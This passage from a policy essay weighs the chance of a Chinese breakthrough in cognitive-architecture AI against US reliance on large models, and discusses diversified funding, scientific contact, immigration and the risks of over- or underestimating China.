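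A surprise could also come from the West. The sympathiser's numbers imply a 9% chance that large models stall, a cognitive route succeeds and China doesn't lead in it (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3). Large models might also find the missing ideas themselves. They already prove theorems, and if they learn to judge research well, the country with the best large models could end up with the best cognitive architecture too.

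### Funding, contact and restraint

Hannas and colleagues want the US government to replace the monoculture with support for several approaches to general AI. This could be worthwhile even if a Chinese surprise is unlikely. Suppose a programme cost $5 billion and lowered each of the last two probabilities by 0.1. The sympathiser's total would fall from 10.5% to 7.2%, so the programme would pay for itself if a surprise would do more than about $150 billion of damage. The sceptic's total would fall from about 1.4% to 0.7%, so the damage would have to exceed about $800 billion. Research on memory or low-power chips could also be useful even if no surprise came.

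One reason to hesitate is that private investors, such as LeCun's, already fund some alternatives. Governments are also not very good at picking scientific winners, although funding several small projects requires less foresight than choosing one. People who worry about losing control of AGI have a more basic objection: more routes to it could mean it arrives sooner. A system whose values and reasoning people could read might be safer than an LLM, but nobody has yet built a general system of this kind.

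Scientific contact costs less, and it addresses the fourth premise by helping each side notice and understand the other's ideas early. It can also transfer know-how, as critics of Zhu's American grants point out. Governments could partly address this by separating exchanges about safety and basic neuroscience from work with military uses, though the distinction is often unclear. Immigration policy also matters. NDTV reports that uncertainty over American visas has encouraged some Chinese researchers abroad to go home.

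Hannas and colleagues object that people who call for an "AGI race" usually equate winning with spending ever more on large models. The criticism is fair, but they also describe a race and warn of a Chinese advantage in their own reports. A reader who missed their qualifications could easily end up wanting a crash programme. American officials would lose nothing by describing Chinese cognitive research as serious, unproven and worth watching, and doing so would give Beijing less reason to start a crash programme of its own.

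Americans both underestimated and overestimated DeepSeek around January 2025. According to American Affairs, commentators overstated its technical advances, and their shock showed how complacent they had been. A country that underestimates a rival could be unprepared for something important, perhaps with little time to respond. Overestimating one does immediate harm, such as rushed safety tests, suspicion of Chinese-born scientists and misspent money.

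In July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's release, the White House was hinting at a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, as @IT reports. Start-ups objected, and 235 companies signed an open letter against restrictions on open models. A ban would have taken cheap tools away from American businesses without slowing down BIGAI or CASIA.
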